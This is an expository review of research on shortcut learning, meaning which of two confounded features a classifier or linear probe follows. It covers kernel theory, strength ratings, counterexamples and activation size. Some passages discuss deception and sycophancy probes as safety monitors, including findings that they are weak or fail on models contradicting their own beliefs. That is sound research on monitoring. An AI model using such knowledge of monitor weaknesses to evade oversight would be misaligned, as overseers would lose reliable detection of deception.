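Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). Adjusting a network's weights to improve its output on one example also changes its outputs on others, and the kernel *k*(*x*, *z*) measures how much a training step on *z* changes the output on *x*. In extremely wide networks, this kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can break down what the network learns into fixed patterns of output, the kernel's *eigenfunctions*. Each pattern has an *eigenvalue*, and the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

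The analysis examines how the learned prediction changes when one feature is amplified slightly more or less. A linear network has only one relevant eigenfunction, so rescaling a feature scales the whole prediction without changing its pattern across inputs. By this measure, the network is equally sensitive to both features. A ReLU network has a second eigenfunction, which is not linear in the input. Rescaling a feature shifts the balance between the two eigenfunctions and so changes the pattern of predictions.

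For ReLU networks, the first difference in sensitivity appears in the ninth derivative and is proportional to *a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂², where *a* is a feature's amplification and *μ* increases with its predictivity. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*, which at equal predictivity is the more available one. *μ* is 1.28 at a predictivity of 0.9 and 1.04 at 0.85, so the less predictive feature would need about 1.24 times the amplification to match the other.

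The result gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size. It also assumes a very wide two-layer network, little variation within each class, and a simplified formula for the ReLU kernel. The experiments on deeper networks show a bias in the same direction, which is some evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on these assumptions.

### Why linear probes can still favour large features

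The theorem seems to contradict the 2026 study of feature strength, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, in which linear probes tend to follow the feature that moves the activations more. But the theorem doesn't imply that a linear classifier ignores size in a held-out cell. It concerns how the prediction changes when someone rescales a feature while the eigenfunctions stay fixed. The linear eigenfunction itself is proportional to

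*a*₁²*μ*₁*z*₁ + *a*₂²*μ*₂*z*₂.

If two equally predictive features point in opposite directions with equal strength, this expression follows the feature with the larger amplification. The squares are the same as in the worked example.

The linear networks that Hermann and colleagues trained showed little bias, and the training data can explain why. With both predictivities at 0.9 and the correlation they chose, the features point to different labels in about 12% of training examples. These examples determine the best weight for each feature. Doubling a feature's size halves its best weight, so with the best weights, the classifier's answers stay the same. Size does affect how quickly training reaches those weights.

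When two features are perfectly confounded, no training example separates them. In the worked example, the classifier could therefore reach the same log-odds from language alone, code alone or any mixture of the two. Gradient descent starting from zero always produces the 4:1 mixture, however long training continues.

A penalty on squared weights has a similar effect, including when there are a few exceptions. To contribute 1 nat, a feature of size 2 needs a weight of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the penalty, while a feature of size 1 needs a weight of 1, which adds 1. Stopping early also favours the larger feature, because the classifier learns it faster. A linear probe can therefore be unbiased on mixed data after long training without a penalty, yet strongly favour the larger feature on confounded data.

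Hermann and colleagues have one result for a linear classifier on fixed activations. They trained only the final layer of a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ordinary photographs, and whether it followed the bird or the background still depended on changes to the background. This doesn't conflict with their theorem, because the frozen layers are nonlinear and a change in the picture can alter how strongly they represent each feature.

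### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) drops the assumption that examples vary little within each class. It treats the data as clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and analyses a linear network. When the cluster centres are perpendicular, the eigenvalue for cluster *k* increases with *π*ₖ‖*μ*ₖ‖², where *π*ₖ is the cluster's share of the data and ‖*μ*ₖ‖ is its centre's distance from zero. The network therefore learns the directions of large clusters faster.

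These directions also keep more influence at the end of training. The final weight on cluster *k*'s direction has the size

*w*ₖ = *π*ₖ‖*μ*ₖ‖ / (*V* + *π*ₖ‖*μ*ₖ‖²),

where *V* is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that one cluster has 95% of the data, another has 5%, and both centres lie at distance 1. If *V* is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, a tenfold difference. If *V* is only 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83. Without variation inside the clusters, a network trained to the end would treat the rare cluster almost as well as the common one. This is an account of imbalance between common and rare combinations of features, so it doesn't directly predict the winner when the conflicting combinations are missing altogether.

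Lim and colleagues warn that eigenvalues could be a poor guide to final influence when cluster centres differ in length, because *w*ₖ eventually falls as ‖*μ*ₖ‖ grows. But a cluster's effect on its own members is the weight multiplied by the length, *π*ₖ‖*μ*ₖ‖² / (*V* + *π*ₖ‖*μ*ₖ‖²), which always increases with length. This product is more relevant than the weight alone for predicting which feature a classifier will follow, and it is consistent with the tendency of linear probes to rely on large features.

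When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, cross-entropy training moves its boundary towards the position that maximises the margin, the distance to the nearest examples. In 2023, Puli and colleagues identified this "max-margin" tendency as the main cause of shortcut learning. Lim and colleagues prove that very strong spectral decoupling instead moves the boundary towards the one that squared error would produce. That boundary still favours the shortcut, so the max-margin tendency can't be the only cause.

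When the theory is applied to real networks, availability has a narrower meaning, which is how well a set of labels aligns with the kernel's top eigenfunctions. In a small ReLU network, enlarging a patch in the corner of digit images made the patch label more available. In an already trained ResNet-18, shortcut labels were more available on average than true labels for photographs of birds and of celebrities.

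This evidence is a weaker test of prediction than it looks. For the photographs, the researchers derived the shortcut labels from the trained network's outputs on test pictures, so they knew the outcome before they compared availabilities. The differences were also small. For the bird pictures with cross-entropy training, the difference averaged 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045 across five runs.

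Lim and colleagues also found a case in which their measure fails. They made the birds in the pictures 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Most of the training pictures showed land birds, and the network first learned to predict "land bird" every time. This raised the availability of the true labels, since most of them are also "land bird". The network later came to rely on the background, and its final predictions matched the background better than the true labels. Yet the background's availability stayed below that of the true labels throughout, so a forecast based on availability would have been wrong.

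Li and colleagues observed a similar shift on coloured digits, where the network learned colour quickly but digit shape dominated later. Adding random noise to the images increased the network's reliance on colour, and training on smaller batches reduced it. Their theory treats training examples as players in an evolutionary game, whose strategies are to strengthen either a shortcut subnetwork or a core subnetwork. It predicts that features explaining more of the variation in the data have an early advantage. Training on all examples at once then favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the core feature.

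The theory assumes that the two subnetworks already exist. Even so, given the batch-size result, a forecast based only on the two features could be wrong, because which feature the classifier follows may also depend on training settings.

### What pretraining changes

Most of these theories describe networks that start from random weights, but a fine-tuned language model starts from weights that already encode many features. Lim and colleagues showed that this difference can change which feature a network follows, using pictures of cats and dogs in which most cats were dark and most dogs bright. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch mainly followed colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection that includes cats and dogs, mainly followed the kind of animal. The availability measure changed in the same direction.

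Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive an exact version of this effect for *diagonal linear networks*. In these simple networks, each input has its own hidden and output weights, which are multiplied to give its total weight. After pretraining, the researchers reset the output weights to a fixed size *γ* and fine-tune the network until it fits the new data perfectly.

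Many solutions may fit, and the theorem identifies the one that fine-tuning selects. Each input *d* has a number

√*k*_d = 2*c*(1 + *λ*)(1 + √(1 + (*β*_d/*c*)²)) + *γ*²,

where *β*_d is the total weight that the input acquired in pretraining, *c* is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and *λ* describes how that scale was divided between the layers. A larger number makes it cheaper for fine-tuning to use the input. For two inputs that are always equal in the fine-tuning data, the theorem implies that their final weights have the ratio √*k*_A : √*k*_B.

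Suppose that pretraining gave input A a weight of 3 and input B none, with *λ* = 0:

| *c* | *γ* | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 87% | 13% |

The fine-tuning data are the same in every row and favour neither input, so which input the classifier follows depends entirely on pretraining and the scale of the weights. When *γ* is zero, the ratio in this example also equals the ratio of the squared hidden weights after pretraining. Hidden weights determine the size of each input's activation, so this is again the rule of squares from the logistic regression. Pretraining makes a feature more available by enlarging its activation, and larger output weights reduce that advantage.

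The general theory distinguishes four regimes by whether fine-tuning depends on the pretrained features and whether it changes them. A smaller initial scale in the earlier layers allows a network to both depend on these features and change them. Anguita and colleagues found that the same scale settings affect generalisation in ResNets trained on images and in Transformers trained on modular arithmetic. These results support the role of the initial scale, but the tests measured performance on new examples, not which of two confounded features a network follows.

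## One strength number per feature, tested on held-out pairs

Most theories of feature preference attribute a feature's advantage to the feature itself, for example to the size of its activation. If they are right, a feature should have roughly the same advantage whichever feature it competes with. The 2026 study tested a simple version of this idea. It assigned each of the 37 features a single number, its *feature strength*, chosen so that the difference between two features' strengths is as close as possible to the margin between them.

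### From contests to ratings

Take three features whose contests give these margins: A beats B by 6 nats, B beats C by 4, and A beats C by 9. No three numbers can reproduce all of this, because the first two margins imply that A should beat C by 10. Least squares finds a compromise. It chooses the strengths *s* that minimise

Σ (*m*ᵢⱼ − (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))²,

where *m*ᵢⱼ is the measured margin of feature *i* over feature *j* and the sum runs over all pairs. Only differences between strengths matter, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, and it is convenient to make them sum to zero. The solution is then 5 for A, −0.67 for B and −4.33 for C.

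| Pair | Measured margin | Difference in strength | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 6 | 5.67 | 0.33 |
| B–C | 4 | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| A–C | 9 | 9.33 | −0.33 |

When every feature has been paired with every other, you can compute a feature's strength by adding up its margins and dividing by the number of features. For A, this gives (6 + 9) / 3 = 5. With 37 features and almost all pairs available, a feature's strength is therefore very nearly its average margin over the other features.

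Sports statisticians use the same calculation. Massey's undergraduate thesis, *Statistical Models Applied to the Rating of Sports Teams* (1997), has a chapter on least-squares ratings. In the University of Notre Dame's teaching notes, *Massey Method*, each game gives one equation. If team 1 beat team 6 by 23 points, team 1's rating minus team 6's should be 23. A season's equations usually contradict one another, so statisticians fit the ratings by least squares.

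The 2026 study compares feature strength to chess Elo ratings. Both turn the difference between two numbers into a forecast. In Elo, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or about 2.3 nats. A classifier outputs log-odds directly, so a single contest between features gives a margin, whereas estimating the odds in chess takes many games because each game shows only who won.

### What a cycle would do

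Strength ratings fail when features beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 3 nats. Each feature's margins sum to zero, so all three get a strength of zero and the ratings predict three ties. The error is larger if the pair A and C is held out, because ratings fitted to the other two pairs predict that A beats C by 6 nats, when C actually beats A by 3.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, show that any set of margins splits into a part that ratings can reproduce exactly and a cyclic part that no ratings can. For three features, the inconsistency is the sum of the margins around the loop, *m*(AB) + *m*(BC) + *m*(CA), which is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 in the first example and 9 in the circular one. If every pair has been compared and this sum is zero for every trio, the ratings fit perfectly. Otherwise, the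 larger the cyclic part, the less the ratings can be trusted. Jiang and colleagues add that cycles need not come from noise. A real cycle among features would mean that the outcome depends on the particular pairing as well as on each feature's strength.

Such cycles were rare in the 2026 study. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 99.7% for probes. Chance alone would give 50%.

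This is good evidence that the features have a stable order, but it doesn't show that their strengths fit a single numerical scale. If A beat B by 6, B beat C by 4 and A beat C by only 2, every winner would fit the order A, B, C, but the signed margins around the loop would sum to 8 instead of the 0 that a scale requires. A separate test is needed to show whether strengths predict the size of a margin.

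### Forecasting the pair that was left out

Least squares fits the strengths to whatever pairs it includes, so a close fit to those pairs is weak evidence that the strengths will predict other pairs. The test leaves out one pair at a time, refits the strengths on the others, and compares the forecast with the measured margin. In the first example, leaving out A–C gives a forecast of 6 + 4 = 10 nats against a measured 9. The error is 1 nat, three times as large as when the fit included that pair.

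With 37 features, there are up to 35 such chains from A to C, each passing through a different third feature. If all the other pairs are available, the least-squares forecast is the average of the chains' predictions. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual contests, so the test mainly measures whether strengths add and subtract.

| | Full fine-tune | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the margin | 0.74 | 0.85 |
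| Correct winner | 92.4% | 96.5% |

R² is the share of the variation in margins that the forecasts account for. With an R² of 0.74, the typical error is about half the standard deviation of the margins, and with 0.85 it is about 40%. If fine-tuned margins had a standard deviation of 10 nats, forecasts would typically miss by about 5 nats. The relationship between strength difference and margin also bent slightly at large differences, especially for probes, so subtracting strengths is only approximately correct.

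The incidental properties of the passages were much worse predictors. Even vocabulary, the best of them, picked the winner only about 67% of the time. But these are weak baselines to compare with the ratings, because none of them uses the results of other contests. A better baseline would count how many opponents each feature has beaten and pick the one with more wins. With so few cycles, this count would probably predict most winners correctly too, so measuring strength in nats would mainly help with predicting margins.

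Wide gaps also make many winners easy to predict. Decisive contests have margins of 5 to 20 nats for probes and 10 to 30 for fine-tuned models, so a forecast can be off by several nats and still be right about the winner. If margins and forecasts were normally distributed around zero, an R² of 0.74 would correspond to about 83% correct winners, and 0.85 to about 87%. The actual percentages are about nine points higher, probably because many of the larger errors occur in lopsided contests, where they don't change the predicted winner. Accuracy on close pairs alone would be more informative, because developers can't predict those by intuition. Some close pairs would remain unpredictable, however, because retraining on the same data can change the winner.

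### A feature that has never competed

In each of these forecasts, both features had already been in dozens of other contests. When a developer has a new feature that has been in none, least squares can't estimate its strength, because any number would fit equally well. So the test shows that past contests predict a further one, but not that anyone can predict the outcome before training a classifier on the feature.

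A harder test leaves out every contest of one feature. For sycophancy, it would work as follows.

1. Remove all contests that involve sycophancy and fit strengths to the other 36 features.
2. Among those 36, find how strength depends on a property that requires no contest to measure, such as activation size.
3. Use this relation to estimate the strength of sycophancy, then predict its margins against the others.
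4. Repeat the procedure for each of the 37 features.

None of the percentages above comes from this test. Its effective sample would also be much smaller, closer to 37 independent trials than to 663, because an error in the estimated strength of a feature such as sycophancy shifts all of that feature's forecasts in the same direction. Even 37 is an overestimate, because some features are similar. A planted common word and a planted invented word are both single marks in an otherwise ordinary passage, so data on one helps a method predict the other. Leaving out all nine triggers at once would be a stricter test.

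A developer could also estimate the new feature's strength by training classifiers on data that confounds it with each of a few features of known strength. Each pairing gives one estimate, the known feature's strength plus the measured margin. If the errors were independent, averaging five estimates would cut the typical error by more than half. This takes far fewer pairings than a full set of 36.

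### Other models and training objectives

Strengths would be more useful if a developer could measure them once, on a small model, and apply them to other models. The author repeated part of the work on four other models, using 100 pairs that cover all 37 features, and computed rank correlations with the strengths from Qwen3-1.7B. The correlations were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes. For fine-tuned models, they were 0.92 for Qwen3-8B, 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B, 0.86 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B, with wide uncertainty around each.

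The near-perfect figures for probes are striking because Llama and OLMo come from different organisations and learned from different text. But a hundred pairs give each feature only five or six opponents, and a hidden flaw in the generated passages could carry over between models along with the ranking. Among fine-tuned models, agreement is lowest for the largest. The author also fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on contests involving the safety-related features and found them all stronger than in the small model, with the largest increase for harmfulness. A small model's ranking is a reasonable first guess for a larger one, but not a safe substitute for measuring safety features in the larger model.

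Other checks changed the training objective or the form of the answer. Some used all 37 features, others only the earlier list of 21:

| Check | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format instead of a bare prompt | 37 | Same winner in 91 of 100 pairs |
| Different label letters or words | 37 | Mostly the same winners |
| Reward model | 21 | Same ranking of style features |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 21 | Same winners in well-separated pairs |
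| Different behaviour for each class | 21 | Same winners in well-separated pairs |
| Labelled examples in the prompt, no training | 21 | Rank correlation of about 0.63 with fine-tuning, over 32 pairs |
| Six features at once | 21 | Agreement between probes and fine-tuning partly breaks down |

The author lists the comparison across models among the checks on 21 features in one place, but elsewhere describes it as using 37 features and 100 pairs. The second description is probably right, since it is more specific.

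A reward model learns to score answers from people's preferences between them. In this check, better answers also had a particular style, and the reward model picked up the same style features that win when a classifier assigns labels. DPO trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the behaviour check, the model learned to act differently on the two classes, for example cheerful on one and gloomy on the other. Its behaviour on the held-out cells then showed which feature it followed.

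For the behaviour and DPO checks, the author reports an "inheritance margin", which is 1 if the behaviour always follows the feature the classifier chose and 0 if there is no relation. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.81 and DPO 0.80, so in both cases the behaviour followed that feature about 90% of the time. Among safety-related behaviours, refusing scored 0.83, caution 0.60 and disclosure 0.56, which means disclosure followed the classifier's feature about 78% of the time.

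These results suggest that the preference is not limited to predicting a letter. However, they are weaker evidence than the table might suggest, because well-separated pairs are easier to predict. The shorter list of features is another limitation. The rank correlation between strengths from probes and from fine-tuning fell from 0.87 on the original 21 features to 0.63 on all 37, so the other checks on 21 features could also give weaker results on the full list.

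### Adding a third cell

When a classifier keeps following the wrong feature, the obvious remedy is to add training data in which the two features disagree. One experiment in the 2026 study added a whole third cell, labelled by the weaker feature. If the weaker feature is code, the training data become Spanish code (X), English prose (Y) and English code (X). The test is then on Spanish prose, which a classifier that follows code should label Y.

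Language alone no longer fits the training labels, because English passages occur in both classes. But the labels still don't determine the class of the fourth cell, Spanish prose. The rules "X if the passage contains code" and "X if the passage contains code or is in Spanish" both fit all three training cells, but only the second assigns Spanish prose to X.

A classifier that only adds up one contribution per feature can make the same mistake. Suppose its log-odds for X are 10 for Spanish code, 3 for English code and −4 for English prose, and that it labels all three training cells correctly. Spanish adds 7 nats to code, so it must also add 7 nats to prose. Spanish prose then gets −4 + 7 = 3, and the classifier wrongly labels it X.

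Across the 663 pairs, the third cell moved nearly every contest 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature. In 69% of cases, this was enough for the classifier to label the fourth cell as intended. The classifier consistently failed once the stronger feature led by more than about 12.7 nats, which is consistent with the third cell adding only 10 to 20. This threshold comes from the same pairs it describes, so it still needs testing on new ones.

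The failures were largely confined to safety-related behaviours such as lying. These are also among the weakest features, which may fully explain the failures. The competing feature also matters. When it changed the entire text, as leetspeak does by swapping letters for digits, the third cell made hardly any difference.

Cognitive psychologists have long used a similar design to study how people form categories. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted it for neural networks and compared three training sets, always testing on the same missing combination. In terms of the code detector, they are:

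| Condition | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Spanish code, English prose | Spanish prose |
| Zero shot | English code, English prose | Spanish prose |
| Partial exposure | Spanish code, English prose, English code | Spanish prose |

In the cue-conflict condition, the two features are perfectly confounded in training. Partial exposure adds a third cell. A *rule-based* learner uses as few features as it can. Partial exposure includes English passages in both classes, so this learner does not use language and classifies Spanish prose correctly. An *exemplar-based* learner compares a new passage with the training examples on every feature. Spanish prose matches Spanish code in language and English prose in type of text, so this learner does not clearly favor either class. Both kinds of learner should succeed in the zero-shot condition, so Dasgupta and colleagues measure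 the exemplar tendency as zero-shot accuracy minus accuracy after partial exposure.

In one test, a small recurrent network had to judge whether film reviews were positive, with the word "film" as the distracting feature. Its accuracy on the missing combination was 19.7% with perfect confounding. Adding a third combination to the training data (partial exposure) raised accuracy to 30.1%, while training on only the two combinations without the word "film" (the zero-shot condition) raised it to 84%.

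The pattern also appeared in photographs of faces. A network learned to recognise men from training data that contained no blond men. Adding photographs of blond women to that data lowered its accuracy on blond men from 75% to 60%, even though the added photographs were correctly labelled and did not contradict the right rule.

The 2026 study measured the benefit of a third cell relative to perfectly confounded data. But a developer who has English code and English prose already has training data in which language does not predict the label, so they would also want to know whether leaving out the Spanish code would work better still.

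Dasgupta and colleagues also compared several pairs of features using the face photographs. Partial exposure did more harm when the network had a stronger preference for the distracting feature under perfect confounding, which fits the finding that third cells fail when the gap in strength is wide. But some harm remained even when the network had no preference, so a strength gap can explain only part of what happens in the fourth cell. The rest depends on how the classifier combines features.

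Whether a network generalises by rule or by exemplar can vary even within one kind of network. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports a partial-exposure test on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They generalised entirely by rule from examples learned in training and entirely by exemplar from examples in the prompt, though pretraining on sequences that required rules overcame the second tendency. Fine-tuned language models also learn through their weights, but their failures to recover the fourth cell at wide gaps in feature strength suggest that such learning produces rules only when neither feature is much stronger than the other.

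### How many counterexamples

In a related experiment, the author added smaller numbers of counterexamples from both conflict cells, again labelled by the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and probes, the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training data. So if 50 counterexamples suffice among 1,000 confounded passages, about 50 should also suffice among 10,000.

Gradient starvation is a plausible explanation. Adding more confounded passages changes little once the classifier is confident about them, and most of the remaining gradient comes from the counterexamples, which the classifier still gets wrong.

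Lovering and colleagues measured the contrary evidence a model needs as a rate. Within each of their experiments, the training set had a roughly constant size, so the rate and number of exceptions rose together and their effects can't be separated. If the number matters rather than the rate, their rates should not carry over directly to larger datasets, and developers may need to collect only a fixed number of exceptions however large the original dataset is.

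### Screening data that already contain exceptions

Datasets collected from real sources usually contain some conflict cases already. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses them to find which surface cues a trained classifier relies on. A language model first proposes cues as short programs that return true or false for any text, and statistical tests keep those that correlate with a label. The method then applies a screen that resembles a test in one held-out cell.

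For the cue "the second sentence contains a negation", which goes with the label "contradiction", the screen selects examples with this cue but a different label. It measures how often the classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" on them and compares this with the rate on examples without the cue. If the classifier made this mistake on 15% of the first group and 5% of the second, and the groups were large enough to rule out chance, the cue would pass.

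Passing the test suggests that the classifier relies on the cue but doesn't prove it. Natural sentences with a negation may differ from others in many ways, and one of these other differences could cause the errors. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore have a language model edit each text to remove the cue while preserving the correct label, then measure how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue falls.

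Ten cues were tested in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may imply the second, contradict it or do neither. All ten passed the screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the edits confirmed nine for BERT and only six for RoBERTa. Removing a cue based on shared words lowered the probability of the associated label by up to 15 percentage points. Three of the cues that BERT relied on had almost no effect on RoBERTa. Both models were trained on the same data, so a correlation in the data can't by itself predict which cues a model will use.

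One of the ten cues, "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second, failed for both models. It had the strongest statistical association with its label, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that even a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance. But the test may have had too little data to detect a real effect. Only 27 edited pairs were available, and removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing the confirmed negation cue did.

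The screen was more clearly too lenient on film reviews. Eight cues consisting of words such as "superb" or "stupid" passed it for BERT, but removing them hardly changed the predictions. These words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect, and the rest of a review usually expresses it too.

Under perfect confounding, the conflict cells are empty, so the screen has no examples to count. Editing a training passage can still produce one from a held-out cell. For example, rewriting Spanish code as English code changes the language but leaves the passage as code. The classifier's log-odds on the new passage then give its commitment in that cell, provided the rewriting changes nothing else the classifier uses.

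## Activation size as a predictor for linear probes

To predict how a new feature will do in contests without running them, researchers need a measurable property that tracks the feature's strength. For linear probes, the best candidate so far is activation size, which is how far a feature moves the model's average activations. A short calculation shows why activation size should predict strength.

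### The additive model

Averaging the activations over a passage's tokens turns the passage into a single point in activation space. Suppose that having feature A moves this point from a baseline *μ* by a vector *u*, and lacking A moves it by −*u*. Feature B does the same with a vector *v*. The average passages in the four cells are then:

| | With B | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| **With A** | *μ* + *u* + *v* | *μ* + *u* − *v* |
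| **Without A** | *μ* − *u* + *v* | *μ* − *u* − *v* |

A's activation difference is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row. This equals 2*u*, because *v* cancels, so A's activation size is twice the length of *u*. B's activation difference is 2*v* by the same argument.

A probe trained on the diagonal learns only from passages around *μ* + *u* + *v* and *μ* − *u* − *v*. The simplest linear probe assigns a new passage to the class with the nearer average, so it measures how far the passage lies from *μ* along the direction *u* + *v*. For the average passage with A but not B, the score is

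(*u* + *v*) · (*u* − *v*) = ‖*u*‖² − ‖*v*‖².

The cross terms cancel, so in this simple model the angle between the two vectors doesn't affect the score. If *u* has length 3 and *v* has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, which is positive, so the probe gives the label that A implies. In the cell with B but not A, the score is −5, so the probe again follows A. Training on the antidiagonal changes the probe's direction to *u* − *v*, but the probe still follows A by the same margin.

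In this model, a feature's strength is proportional to its squared activation size, and the margin is the difference between the two features' strengths. That would explain why a single number per feature predicts probe margins so well. The same rule of squares appeared in the logistic regression example. Because the sizes are squared, the same difference in size produces a larger margin when both features are large. For example, sizes of 3 and 2 give a difference in squares of 5, but sizes of 6 and 5 give 11.

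### What the calculation assumes

The result is exact for a probe that compares distances to the two class averages. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for example, uses such a probe, called a "mass-mean probe", as one of its baselines for detecting deception.

The result holds approximately for logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights, which the 2026 study used. When all the weights are zero, the probe gives every passage a probability of 50%, so every passage has the same influence on the first update. If the classes are the same size, this update points along the difference between the class averages. A strong penalty keeps the weights small and their direction close to that difference.

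With a weaker penalty, the probe also adapts to how much passages vary within each class. Suppose *u* has length 3 and passages typically vary by 3 in that direction, while *v* has length 2 and passages vary by 1 in its direction. Measured against this variation, the squared lengths are (3/3)² = 1 and (2/1)² = 4, so the probe follows B even though B has the smaller activation size. The cross terms still cancel if we measure all lengths and angles in these adjusted units, but raw activation size is then the wrong predictor.

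Scores also have to be rescaled to give margins in nats. The average training passage scores (*u* + *v*) · (*u* + *v*), which is 13 if the vectors are perpendicular. If the probe favors the correct label for such a passage by 10 nats, a held-out score of 5 is worth 10 × 5/13, or about 3.8 nats. Shortening *v* to 0.5 raises this to about 9.5 nats, and removing *v* entirely raises it only to 10. A limit like this may be why the margins in the 2026 study bend slightly at large differences in strength.

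The author also expects the relation to be only approximate, partly because strength grows with the square of activation size, so the relation is curved. Features are not perfectly additive either. For instance, Spanish code still contains English keywords, so language may move the activations less in code than in prose. Averaging over tokens also discards information about where in a passage a feature occurs.

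### Size and strength in the 2026 study

For the passage-averaged probe, a feature's strength closely followed its activation size across the 37 features. Leetspeak and language, which change almost every token, were among the strongest. The relation also held for artificial features such as a planted random string and text in capitals, so it doesn't seem to depend on a feature being a natural property of writing.

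Averaging over tokens explains much of the difference between a mark and a style. Suppose a planted string occupies 5 of a passage's 200 tokens, moves their activations by 40 units each, and affects no other tokens. It then moves the average by only 1 unit. A style that moves every token's activation by 3 units moves the average by 3, so its squared size is nine times as large.

The close fit is partly expected, because a probe that points along the difference between the class averages must follow the feature with the larger activation size if the features add. The finding is therefore mainly evidence that features add up well enough in the model's activations, and weaker evidence about how probes learn.

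The same generator produced the passages used to measure activation size and those used in the contests. If false passages shared a hidden cue, such as a particular tone, it would increase the measured activation size of lying and also make the probe more likely to follow lying in the contests. The forecast would still succeed, but part of the measured size would come from the tone.

The author also rewrote passages to make the losing feature more extreme, for example by making every sentence an obvious lie. This moved the probe's commitment towards that feature by only 0.22 nats on average and changed the winner in just one of 663 contests. If the additive model is right, activation size should have barely changed either. Comparing activation sizes before and after the rewriting would test the model more directly than a correlation across features.

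### How the ranking changes with depth

Researchers can train a probe on the activations from any layer of a language model. In the 2026 study, most features kept roughly the same rank from layer to layer, but a few moved a long way. Language ranked high in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle ones and reached the top near the end. Code fell from the early layers to the late ones. The feature for whether a passage argues for a thesis ranked low in the early and late layers and near the top in the middle ones.

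The author's explanation is that the middle layers represent more abstract properties. This is plausible, since the language of a passage matters more for predicting its next word than for what it means. A developer should measure activation size in the layer that the probe will use, because which of two confounded features the probe follows can depend on the layer.

The features that matter most for safety monitoring, which are lying, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI, were among the weakest at every layer. Harmfulness and refusal varied more in the middle layers, so the choice of layer could matter for detectors of those two.

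### Measuring size without all four cells

Activation size is hard to use as a forecast in practice. The study averaged each feature's activation difference over all four cells of the grid so that the other feature would cancel. A developer with perfectly confounded data has only two cells, for example Spanish code and English prose. The difference between their averages is 2(*u* + *v*), and the developer can't tell from those data how much of it comes from language and how much from code. As with extractability, a developer who had the other two cells could simply train on them.

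One possible reply is that the developer could measure each feature in other text, estimating the size of language from Spanish and English news articles, and the size of code from English programming tutorials with and without code. The forecast requires only these two sizes, so the developer doesn't need passages with the missing combinations of features.

Nobody appears to have tested this on confounded pairs. A first test could use the study's existing passages to estimate the size of the language feature from grids that pair it with features other than code, then predict the outcome when language is confounded with code. This would probably work, since strengths fitted on other pairs already predict a left-out pair well. But all those passages come from the same generator and mostly concern everyday topics, so success would not show that sizes estimated on news articles carry over to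 a developer's data.

A feature like deception gives reason for doubt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on several kinds of deception data, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on instructed false answers scored at least 0.998 on new examples of the same kind. On examples where a model contradicts its own estimated beliefs, they scored between 0.15 and 0.75, with three of the four well below chance.

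When the direction of activation differences changes this much between datasets, it is risky to assume that their length stays the same, though in principle it could. Without that assumption, the developer would need to measure deception in text much like the target data, which they lack.

### Reading reliance from a trained classifier

Once a classifier has been trained, researchers can examine which features it uses instead of forecasting them. In a linear layer, the score for a class is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight. Before training, researchers can estimate these products from activation size by assuming that training will give each feature a weight proportional to its size. Each estimated product is then proportional to the square of the feature's size.

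*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) describes how Singla and Feizi applied the idea to image classifiers. The last layer of such a network computes class scores from learned features. For each class, the method selects the five features that contribute most to the score. People then look at the images that activate each feature most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judge whether the feature is part of the object ("core") or part of something else in the picture ("spurious"). Across all 1,000 of ImageNet's classes, this gave 5,000 class-feature pairs, and people judged 630 of them spurious. For 15 classes, all five features were spurious.

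Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used these judgements to test whether other networks rely on the same features. They ranked the images in each class by how strongly the spurious features were active, so that otters in water came near the top and otters on land near the bottom. The *spurious gap* is a network's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. The average gap was positive for all 89 networks they tested, and accuracy was typically 10 to 30 percentage points lower when the spurious features were absent.

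The gaps varied 3.1 times as much across classes as across networks, and the average correlation between two networks' gaps was 0.69. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data influence these biases far more than the training method does. If so, a developer could train one easily interpreted classifier, identify its spurious features, and predict that other classifiers trained on the same data will use them too. The text results from *UNMASK* are a reason for some caution, because RoBERTa almost ignored three cues that BERT had learned from the same examples.

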